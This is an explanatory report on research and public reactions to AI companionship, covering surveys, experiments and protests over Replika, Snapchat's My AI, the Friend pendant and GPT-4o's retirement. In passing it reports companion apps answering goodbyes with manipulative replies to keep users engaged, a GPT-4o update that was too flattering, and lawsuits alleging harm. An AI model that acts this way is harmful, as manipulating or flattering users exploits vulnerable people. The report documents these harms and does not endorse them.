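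Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children. Among AI users, the share rose with age, from 29% of those aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 13% of AI users had these discussions at least once a week.

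About a third of children have talked to AI about how they feel, but few would go to it first. Asked where they would go first with feelings or personal problems, 56% of the children surveyed said a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For homework, 23% would go to a chatbot first.

The children whose first choice was AI were disproportionately unhappy. They made up 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or less out of 10, and 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Among AI users, 48% of those who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who did not find it hard at all. An average for all children is therefore a poor guide to the children adults worry about most.

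A larger survey by the JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, appears to show far more emotional use. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the survey's 5,500 students, also aged 9 to 17, used AI both for schoolwork and as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That description covers practical help with stress as well as reassurance. A 17-year-old whom NPR interviewed uses a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many, while a 15-year-old was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

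The most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, has a similar weakness. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters" to talk with at any time, but that the category could include ChatGPT and Claude. A teenager who used ChatGPT only for essays might well have answered yes. About a third of respondents had used these products for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversations. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives much lower figures for narrower uses, with 9% for a friend or best friend and 8% for romance or flirting.

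James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the 2025 results showed a generation "replacing human connection with machines". His organisation was then supporting a ban on companion products for minors. Its survey found that 80% of teenagers put real friendships first, which fits his description poorly. That result is much more consistent with Gallup's finding a year later that most young people who talk to AI also have friends. But a third of the teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and it would be wrong to dismiss that because they still preferred their friends overall.

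### Do people want more friends than they have?

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known commercial argument for AI friends in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI probably wouldn't replace in-person relationships, but could supply some of the connection that many people want and lack. He expected the stigma around AI relationships to fade as people learned to explain why they valued them.

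The argument holds only if people have fewer friends than they want and talking to AI provides some of what is missing. Elon's survey partly tests both conditions, because companion users also answered questions about their human relationships.

Elon's data fit poorly with Zuckerberg's claims about how many friends people have and want. Of its companion users, 3% had no close relationships, 21% had one or two, 41% had three to five and 35% had six or more. Even taking the lowest number in each bracket, the average is about four, though this count includes family and Zuckerberg's did not. If the typical person wanted 15 friends, nearly all of these users would have far fewer than they wanted. Yet 77% were satisfied with the number of close friends they had, and 12% were dissatisfied.

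People can be satisfied with what they have and still welcome more, and the question was another that invited agreement. Some respondents may have been satisfied because they had AI to talk to. But Elon had selected people who use chatbots for personal and social purposes, among others. If a shortage of friends were the main reason for using AI, that shortage should have been easy to find among these respondents.

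The second part of the argument does better. The table divides the companion users by how many close relationships they have.

| | None to two | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather talk with friends or family | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Would rather talk with AI | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Value both similarly | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| Consider AI a friend | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| Satisfied with their number of close friends | 69% | 72% | 87% |
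| Often go several days without much social interaction | 74% | 57% | 45% |

People with few close relationships were almost six times as likely as those with many to prefer talking with AI. They made up about a quarter of the sample but about half of those who preferred AI. So AI companionship appeals most to the people Zuckerberg had in mind. But even in this group, nearly twice as many preferred talking with friends or family as preferred talking with AI.

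The last two rows show that most people in every group were satisfied with their number of friends, but 56% of the whole sample often went several days without much social interaction, as did 45% of those with six or more close relationships. Some of them may like it that way. Others may have all the friends they want but not see them enough because of distance, children or working hours. A chatbot could keep them company on a quiet evening without becoming another friend.

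Zhang and colleagues also found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, though the link was weak. Having few friends may make AI company more attractive, but network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the site together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name it.

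The study also did not find that AI made up for a lack of friends. Users with small networks tended to report lower wellbeing, and the gap was no smaller among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Only about 130 people used chatbots this way, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. People who used chatbots for companionship also reported lower wellbeing in general, while those who used chatbots more intensively for any purpose reported higher wellbeing. These results come from a single survey, so they can't show whether companionship use lowered wellbeing or whether unhappy people turned to chatbots for comfort.

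Counting friends also leaves out part of what people want from friendship. One of Elon's respondents thought talking to AI resembled friendship in some ways, because revealing more led to deeper conversations. But they thought the AI didn't care about them, and that its self-worth didn't depend on how they felt about it. "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships," they wrote. Someone who wants more friends may want more people who need them, or more people who listen to them, which a chatbot can imitate.

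## Experiments on why people refuse or choose AI company

### Why people deny that it is a real relationship

People who reject AI companions may still expect them to do some things well. Ethical Psychology's *Why Most Resist AI Companions* (2025) reproduces the summary of three studies by De Freitas and colleagues. In the first, people agreed that AI companions are more available and less judgmental than human ones, as the apps advertise. But they did not consider a relationship with one "true", because it could not involve things like mutual caring. The second study traced this view to a belief that AI cannot understand or feel emotion, which would make any relationship with it one-sided.

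In the third study, people talked to an AI companion. Afterwards they were more willing to accept one and had a higher opinion of its advertised abilities, but they were no more likely to think it could offer a true relationship. The interviews of the 2010s had mixed complaints about what machines could do with complaints about the role they were given. In this study, a conversation reduced doubts about ability but not the objection to the role.

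But people may use a chatbot even if they refuse to call what they have with it a relationship. Many who use chatbots for emotional support would probably agree that the chatbot doesn't care about them.

People who know AI relationships well also argue about whether the intimacy is real. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, found that this was the most sustained debate. Some commenters said that a language model only assembles text, so there is nobody to connect with. Others answered that the feelings it gives them are real, and one compared it to a long-distance relationship. Others pointed out that human partners fake affection too. Much of this dispute is about whether a relationship needs two parties who feel something, rather than about what the software is.

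Some Replika users in *Digital Companionship* felt morally responsible for their companion, whether or not they thought it had human abilities.

People can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone may give the lack of mutual care as their reason when they are actually put off by the style of the replies. An experimenter can check this by showing people the same replies and changing only who they believe wrote them.

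### The label effect

People rate the same message differently depending on whether they think an AI or a human wrote it, which researchers call the label effect. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on students at German universities.

Each student went through a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of increasingly personal questions, including one about their most treasured memory. After answering each question, the student read the partner's answer. There was no live partner, but random pauses made the exchange feel live. The researchers had collected some of the partner's answers from six students in a laboratory. They got the rest by asking PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now very old, to invent six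 students and answer as them.

For the test of labels, 334 students read either the human answers or the AI ones. The researchers told some that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI, so about half had the wrong idea of who had written the answers. Afterwards, each student chose one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner. The table gives the average for each group on this nine-point scale. (The figures for the AI label are approximate, worked out from the published averages.)

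| Who wrote the answers | Students who thought "human" | Students who thought "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Human | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, a small effect that accounted for about 1.5% of the variation between students. Closeness still rose between the warm-up questions and the end, by 1.0 points among students who thought their partner was an AI and by 1.2 among those who thought their partner was human.

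According to the paper's title, AI does better than humans "only when labelled as human". The table fits that claim, but chance alone would produce a pattern like this about one time in six (p = 0.155), so the AI's advantage may not depend on the label.

Students who thought their partner was human wrote longer answers, 198 words against 182, and students who wrote more felt closer. Perhaps students who thought they were talking to a machine made less effort and so got less out of the conversation, or feeling close may have made people write more. The design may also have exaggerated the penalty, because students with an "AI" partner had to read its reminiscences about its life and its description of its degree course.

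*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reviews two earlier experiments on the same effect. In one, people described a complicated situation in their own lives. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but labelling a reply as AI took away some of the benefit. In the other, an AI wrote every reply, and people found a reply more empathetic if they thought it came from a human. The more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit it, the less empathetic they found it.

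Onlookers seem to care less about whether a reply is labelled as AI or human. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's experiences. Participants preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, and still did when they knew who had written each one. A person who is upset may want a reply to come from someone who means it, whereas an onlooker only has to decide whether it is kind and well put.

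### Choosing a human or an AI

In all of the experiments above, the researchers decided who would reply. Wenger and colleagues let people choose, and truthfully told them whether the replies came from a human or an AI. They asked people to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. People then picked a sympathetic reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and rated it.

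In three experiments with 543 people, participants chose the deck of human replies over the deck of AI replies 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet in the first two experiments, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, participants rated the AI replies more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The third experiment used human replies picked for their quality, some of them written by crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. Much of the AI's lead in the first two experiments was therefore due to the ordinary quality of the human replies.

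Many people would rather have an awkward letter from someone who took the trouble to write than a polished one from a machine, even while admitting that the machine's is better written. So what Wenger and colleagues call a paradox may not be one. However, people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, which counts against this explanation.

Participants only rated replies from a deck they had picked, so the experiments can't show how an AI reply feels to someone who wanted a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three studies that recruited 1,951 people. Each person recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or with another participant. Most people chose the AI in every study (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2%).

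This reverses what Wenger and colleagues found, probably because the human option was different. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, people chose a listener for a conversation about their own lives, and the human was a stranger who might judge them. In Wenger and colleagues' first three experiments, the events were imaginary and participants didn't have to confide in anyone. AI's popularity in the newer studies therefore doesn't mean most people would choose it over a friend.

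Shi and colleagues also asked people what they expected from each listener, on seven-point scales. The answers differed greatly between those who chose the AI and those who chose a human:

| Expectation | People who chose the AI | People who chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human better by 0.1 | Human better by 2.2 |
| Not judging | AI better by 1.9 | No clear difference |
| Good advice | AI better by 0.6 | Human better by 1.3 |
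| Confidentiality | AI better by 1.0 | Human better by 1.0 |

People who chose the AI expected it to comfort them about as well as a human would and to judge them much less. People who chose a human weren't especially afraid of judgment, and they thought a machine would be far worse at comforting them. The doubts about whether machines can feel that De Freitas and colleagues identified may therefore matter most to people who have little fear of being judged by a human listener.

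### Getting the listener you did not ask for

In two of the three studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people, regardless of what they had asked for, to a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or another participant, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

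This design separates the effect of the listener from the effect of "choice congruence", the researchers' term for receiving support from the source one had chosen. Of the 944 people in the analysis, 515 got the kind of listener they wanted and 429 did not.

People who had chosen the AI and got it were by far the happiest with their conversation. On seven-point scales, they enjoyed it 1.1 points more than people who talked to a human, and were at least 1.2 points more satisfied. People who had wanted a human and got the AI did not enjoy it significantly more than those who talked to a human, or find it more empathetic. But they were about half a point more satisfied, so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. Among people who talked to a human, it made no detectable difference whether they had asked for one.

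The AI seems to have replied similarly to willing and unwilling partners. Shi and colleagues had a language model score how empathetic the AI's replies were, and the scores were the same for both groups. The two groups apparently responded differently to similar replies.

The researchers assigned the listeners at random but could not assign preferences, and people who picked the AI already thought more highly of it. The result therefore doesn't show that choosing the AI made it better company. Offering a choice to someone who dislikes the idea of confiding in a machine wouldn't necessarily make them enjoy it. The result does affect how we should read the many experiments in which AI outscored humans, because their averages may depend heavily on participants who were happy to talk to a machine.

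The human listeners also set a low standard. They were strangers earning $3.40 for the whole study, and they wrote about 15 words at a time, while the AI wrote 57. People who had asked for a human got 0.7 points less emotional support than they had expected. A friend who knew the story might have done much better.

### What people chose next

After the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would want to talk to next time, an AI or a human stranger. The AI was the choice of 70.1% of those who had just talked to one, and 45.5% of those who had just talked to a human. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. That is true in comparison with talking to a human, but people's original choices show where most of the difference came from:

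| | Chose AI at the start | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Talked to a human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The total barely changed among people who talked to the AI. Some who had first wanted a human switched to wanting an AI, but nearly as many who had first wanted an AI must have switched away. The large change was among people who talked to a human, many of whom decided they would like to do so again. They did so even though the question now called the human a "stranger" instead of "another participant", which is unlikely to have made the option more attractive.

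People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.1 points higher than they had beforehand. People who talked to a human stranger for five minutes rated the listener 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected. Fear of judgment was the biggest reason people preferred the AI, and talking to a human considerably reduced it.

### A month of conversation

Answers given straight after a five-minute chat may reflect a passing mood, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics, or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, people marked whether they would choose a chatbot, a human, or both for talking about personal issues. The table shows the answers of the 981 people in the analysis.

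| Topics | Would choose a chatbot, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people want to confide in it more, and made some people less inclined to choose a human. A month of impersonal conversations did not increase people's desire to confide in it. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would still have chosen a human than a chatbot.

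People who picked their own topics moved almost as far towards the chatbot as the personal group did, although the paper's summary states that preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal". Only 9.6% of the conversations on self-chosen topics were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Perhaps a little personal talk is enough to shift preferences, or perhaps people came to like the chatbot because they enjoyed conversations they had chosen.

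The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were not included in the analysis. If people who disliked discussing their feelings with ChatGPT were more likely to drop out when they had to do it daily, those who remained would be unusually keen on it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, which deals with only part of this problem.

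The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues makes the main result more believable, because it used a different model and different measures. It varied both the topic and the AI's warmth. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 7.4 points keener to seek AI companionship in future than people who discussed British politics. A warm manner added slightly less, at 5.8 points.

### More wanting, no lasting benefit

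The same British participants answered standard questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Those with a warm AI ended up no better or worse than those with a cold one, with differences of at most 0.05 of a standard deviation (the usual unit for how much people vary). The margins of error are consistent with at most a small benefit.

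People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The emotional conversations probably did no direct harm, because the emotional group had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group had better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people lost an opportunity by spending the time on their feelings, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to talk once or every day.

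The MIT and OpenAI trial also gave little sign that more AI company is better. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, its main finding was that heavy use of ChatGPT doesn't make people feel good. Compared with typing, talking by voice reduced loneliness and dependence among light and moderate users, but this advantage declined with heavy use. The researchers set the topic and the type of voice, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Cathy Fang, who worked on the trial, asked whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT heavily.

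These results seem to conflict with De Freitas and colleagues' finding that AI companions relieve loneliness. But the British trial mainly compared two AIs, so any benefit that both provided would not have shown up in that comparison. The studies also covered different lengths of time, and an AI companion could relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues also found a short-term benefit. People felt 2.9 points more positive after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, and this advantage shrank over the weeks.

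### Whether continued use shows a preference

Talking to an AI every evening does not necessarily mean that someone likes it, because some AI companions try to keep users from leaving. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement afterwards by up to 14 times, and De Freitas and colleagues found that enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

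These tactics mostly explain why a conversation goes on too long, not why someone opens the app again the next day. Some people may stay away because the app annoyed them. The British trial is more informative about regular use over weeks, because it varied how warm the AI was.

Nearly a quarter of the participants in that trial came to want the AI more, judging by their sadness when conversations ended, while liking it less. This figure isn't very meaningful alone, because wanting and liking can each go up or down, and if both had changed at random, about a quarter of people would have ended up in each of the four combinations. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 12 people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI instead of political ones with a cold AI, about one more person showed this pattern.

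Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting the AI. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, and people are often sad when a holiday ends without being dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour, by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it only once. Some probably did so just out of politeness or curiosity.

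More worryingly, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, while their sadness at parting from it grew. Both changes were faster with warm AIs. In a developing friendship, we would expect people to grow more attached because they feel better understood.

People whose social lives were worse at the start of the study found the AI less engaging than others did, but were keener on AI companionship at the end. If they keep using it, it may be because they have few alternatives, not because they particularly enjoy it.

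People can also start using AI for comfort without deciding to. In a separate paper, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common picture of lonely people deliberately seeking out companion apps. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companionship, most of whose members had come to it unintentionally while using general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to improve his job application and mentions that he is dreading the interview. It replies kindly, and the next time he is anxious he goes straight to it. A year later, his chat history would suggest a strong preference for confiding in AI, but the chats may have created much of that preference.

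Continued use is still some evidence of what people want. The largest group in the British trial came to both like and want the AI more. The evidence would be stronger if people kept choosing the AI when they could leave easily, had someone else to talk to, and had spent some time without it. The trial could not test this because participants were paid to return.

### How contact can warm people while the public cools

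In most of these experiments, talking to an AI made people more open to it. Hwang, Anthis and Noh (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions, and by the third week the participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. Yet between 2021 and 2026, as Americans had more contact with AI, they became more worried about it and less concerned for its welfare.

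This is partly because the experiments mostly measured whom people would talk to, or how they felt about one particular chatbot, while the polls measured attitudes to AI in general.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of evidence overlap on at least one subject. After a month with a warm AI, people in the British trial believed somewhat more strongly (by 4.9 points) that AI is conscious and has feelings, although most remained sceptical. In the American AIMS survey, people's tendency to attribute feelings to AI rose at first but was back at its 2021 level by 2026. If contact has the same effect outside experiments, something else must be cancelling it out.

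Most contact with AI is probably too impersonal to have much effect. People mostly use chatbots for practical tasks, and much of the public doesn't use them at all. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a month of non-personal conversation did not make people keener to confide in a chatbot. In the British trial, a single conversation with a warm AI had no detectable effect a month later.

The number of people willing to confide in a chatbot could fall even if personal conversations with one make some people more willing. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 spend a month having such conversations, and 12 of them become willing to confide in a chatbot, which is about the rate in the MIT and OpenAI trial. If alarming news puts off 50 people in the group who had been willing, the total still falls by 38 that month.

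The experiment by Hou and colleagues showed that real news stories can have such an effect. When Americans' worry jumped in 2023, contact could not have done much to offset it, because most of them had not yet had any.

Unlike polls, the experiments also tend to leave out the people least likely to warm to AI. People who hate the idea of talking to a chatbot are unlikely to sign up to do it every day for a month, and participants who find they dislike it can drop out.

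Comparing users with non-users would not solve this problem, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. In the British trial, people who were already heavy users of AI ended up 19.9 points keener on future AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used it. Being randomly assigned a warm AI instead of a cold one made less than a third as much difference. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, since people with a cold AI were also using one, but the difference in size suggests that much of the gap between users and non-users existed before the trial.

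Contact outside the laboratory is also less pleasant. Shi and colleagues told their AI to be friendly, supportive and empathetic, and nobody had to use it to get anything done. In everyday life, people also encounter AI when a company replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot, or when their employer makes them use it. This might help explain why people in the 2024 AIMS survey who had more kinds of contact with AI felt more threatened by it.

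## Protests against AI as a social presence, and against its removal

Since 2023, some people have protested when companies put AI that talks into their inboxes, social media feeds and trains. Others have protested when companies took away talking AI they were fond of. Protesting takes more effort than answering a poll, so it shows how strongly some people feel. It doesn't show how many people feel that way, because contented people rarely post about their views.

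### Replika and Snapchat, 2023

In early February 2023, Replika users noticed that their companions, which used to join readily in sexual conversations, now changed the subject. PC Gamer reported that Replika's maker, Luka, had not announced the change, and that users were mourning their "lobotomized" companions and demanding the old ones back. Tech Newsday's *AI chatbots used for X-rated activity draws scrutiny* (2023) describes one of the angry users, Travis Butterworth, whose three-year relationship with an avatar called Lily Rose had moved from friendship to romance and then to erotic roleplay.

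On 3 February, as Inquirer Technology reported in *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023), the Italian data protection agency barred the app from handling Italians' data. The agency considered the app a risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people, partly because it did not check users' ages. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, also cited safety as her reason for removing sexual content. The Decoder quotes her as saying that the company did not yet see how to make an unfiltered model "really safe for everyone". Users answered that Luka's own advertisements had promised them sexual content, and collected the advertisements as proof. They had a good case, because Luka had advertised and sold this content and then removed it without warning.

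In late March, Luka restored erotic roleplay for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users. Replika had roughly 250,000 paying subscribers at the time. Nobody counted how many of them were upset, but Luka evidently thought the protest justified giving in. The Italian Data Protection Authority later fined the company €5 million.

The next protest was against an arrival. In April 2023, Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, gave every user a chatbot called My AI and placed it at the top of their list of chats, above their friends. BGR's *You Have To Pay To Get Rid Of Snapchat's New My AI* pointed out that people had first had to pay to get the chatbot, and now had to pay to be rid of it. (In May, Trend Micro's *What Is My AI on Snapchat?* (2023) disputed that removing it cost money.)

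The Washington Times (2023) reported that Snapchat's rating in the American App Store fell from 3.05 to 1.67 out of 5, while daily reviews rose to at least five times the usual number. Three-quarters of the new reviews gave one star. The ratings understated the anger, because many of the five-star reviews also attacked Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, according to Social Media Today. It attributed the anger mainly to Snapchat putting the chatbot in people's personal inboxes. Tubefilter (2023) found that some reviewers had ethical or safety concerns, while others just wanted a way to remove the chatbot.

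The reviewers were a tiny share of Snapchat's users. One analytics company counted the phrase "AI" 2,973 times in a week of reviews, when more than 380 million people used the app every day. Snapchat's parent company said 150 million people had messaged My AI by June, though people might try a chatbot at the top of the screen without wanting it there. But the number of daily users grew that spring, so the annoyance drove few people away, and Snapchat kept the chatbot.

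### Meta's AI profiles and "clanker"

In September 2023, Meta created Facebook and Instagram accounts for a set of AI characters, with names, biographies and artificial photographs. Hardly anyone noticed them until late December 2024, when a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, told the Financial Times that he expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. People then found the old profiles, including "Liv", whose biography described a Black queer mother of two. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its creators, it replied that none of them were Black. Chatbots often make up such details, but critics were already offended that Meta had invented a minority identity and a family for its software.

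Users also found they could not block some of the profiles. Meta deleted the profiles within days, saying that a bug had caused the blocking problem and that the accounts were an early experiment. Meta lost little by deleting them, because they had few followers and most had stopped posting months earlier.

In the summer of 2025, people on TikTok and X began calling robots and chatbots "clankers". The word comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it as an insult for enemy robots. US senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill on call centres, saying that people should not have to talk to a clanker if they did not want to. Many people used the word as a joke, often in sketches about a future in which families disapprove of a child's robot partner. Some sketches borrowed so heavily from racist jokes that other users objected.

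The insult shows that resentment of AI had become common enough to joke about, but its spread doesn't measure how many people share the feeling. People use it to insist that chatbots are only machines, even though slurs are normally aimed at people. Those who use one for chatbots are, at least in play, treating them as a kind of people.

### The first withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. At the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

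*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. One user said of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another did not care whether GPT-5 was smarter, since "A lot of smart people are assholes." A third called the model a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal a huge blow.

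Lai argues that people turned private grievances into a collective protest because OpenAI had taken away their choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the category for rights included language about choice and consent, which made some overlap with posts about lost choice almost inevitable. The effect was also concentrated in 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which made claims about rights.

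The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Lai acknowledges that these users may not represent the many who said nothing, and that people writing in public may exaggerate their grief.

### The Friend pendant

Seven weeks later, New Yorkers were protesting against Friend, an AI pendant that almost none of them owned. The pendant listens to its wearer's day through a microphone and comments by text message. In September 2025, its inventor, Avi Schiffmann, spent more than $1 million advertising it on the city's public transport, including over 11,000 advertisements in trains and more than 1,000 platform posters. The posters defined a friend as someone who listens, responds and supports you. People scrawled on them that AI was not a friend and that the company was profiting from loneliness. The brewer Heineken published a parody recommending beer as a better way to make friends.

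Schiffmann said that he had left white space for people to write on, and that he wanted to start a discussion about isolation rather than replace friendship. That explanation suits him, because it lets him count even hostile graffiti as a success. Sales are a better test of whether people wanted the product. By his own account, he had sold only about 3,000 pendants by that autumn, although far more people had tried the free chatbot on his website. Early reviewers found the pendant awkward to talk to, so the poor sales don't prove that people rejected the idea of it.

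The pendant raised a privacy problem that My AI had not, because people near the wearer had no say in whether it listened to them. Letting buyers switch it off would not fully answer that objection. In July 2026, Schiffmann relaunched it with a speaker so it could talk aloud. Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, reported that it now cost $249 and the privacy objections had not changed. Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, found the ideas behind it about how people should use AI as off-putting as before.

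### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the restored GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users preferred its warmth and needed time to move their work. It added that it had since made newer models more customisable and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% probably meant several hundred thousand people. Most users did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had the option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Since September, OpenAI had also sometimes switched people to another model in the middle of emotional conversations, which may have driven away those who valued GPT-4o most.

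The #keep4o movement called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. Some users tried to build their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

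*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Posting peaked around the February retirement. There were many more accounts than the 381 in Lai's study, but they were still a very small share of the people who used GPT-4o.

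GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts by content. About 40% of those it could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each of these could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
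| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public interest or wider ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but most of these posts did not mention it. *Keep4o* was therefore partly an ordinary consumer protest by people who had paid for something and wanted it back.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and did not find a loss of empathy. It suggests that the protest was grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. But grief can be reasonable too, just as someone who moves to a new town may reasonably miss their old neighbours even if the new ones are equally kind. A user can also prefer one model's writing style for good practical reasons.

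OpenAI had reasons for dropping GPT-4o that it did not mention in its announcement. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. The warmth that some users were defending may have helped make the model dangerous for others.

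### China's AI partners

The Chinese government ordered the largest withdrawal so far. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that day. Alibaba closed Qwen's at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app. Many doubted that the characters would be the same there.

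Users flooded the companies with complaints. According to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), some uninstalled the apps in protest, while others urged people to call the authorities. Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, compared the shutdown to parents forcing a couple apart. Many Chinese people suspected that the government's motive was to get women to have more children, but experts quoted in the report cited concern about mental health, especially after suicides in the United States.

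The title of Stanciuc (2026), *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, is more dramatic than the figures support. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, but some users had made several, and many characters were not romantic partners. Nobody has published a newer count. The number of characters has probably risen since then, because Doubao had grown to 382 million monthly users by June 2026, but we don't know how many people lost a companion they cared about.

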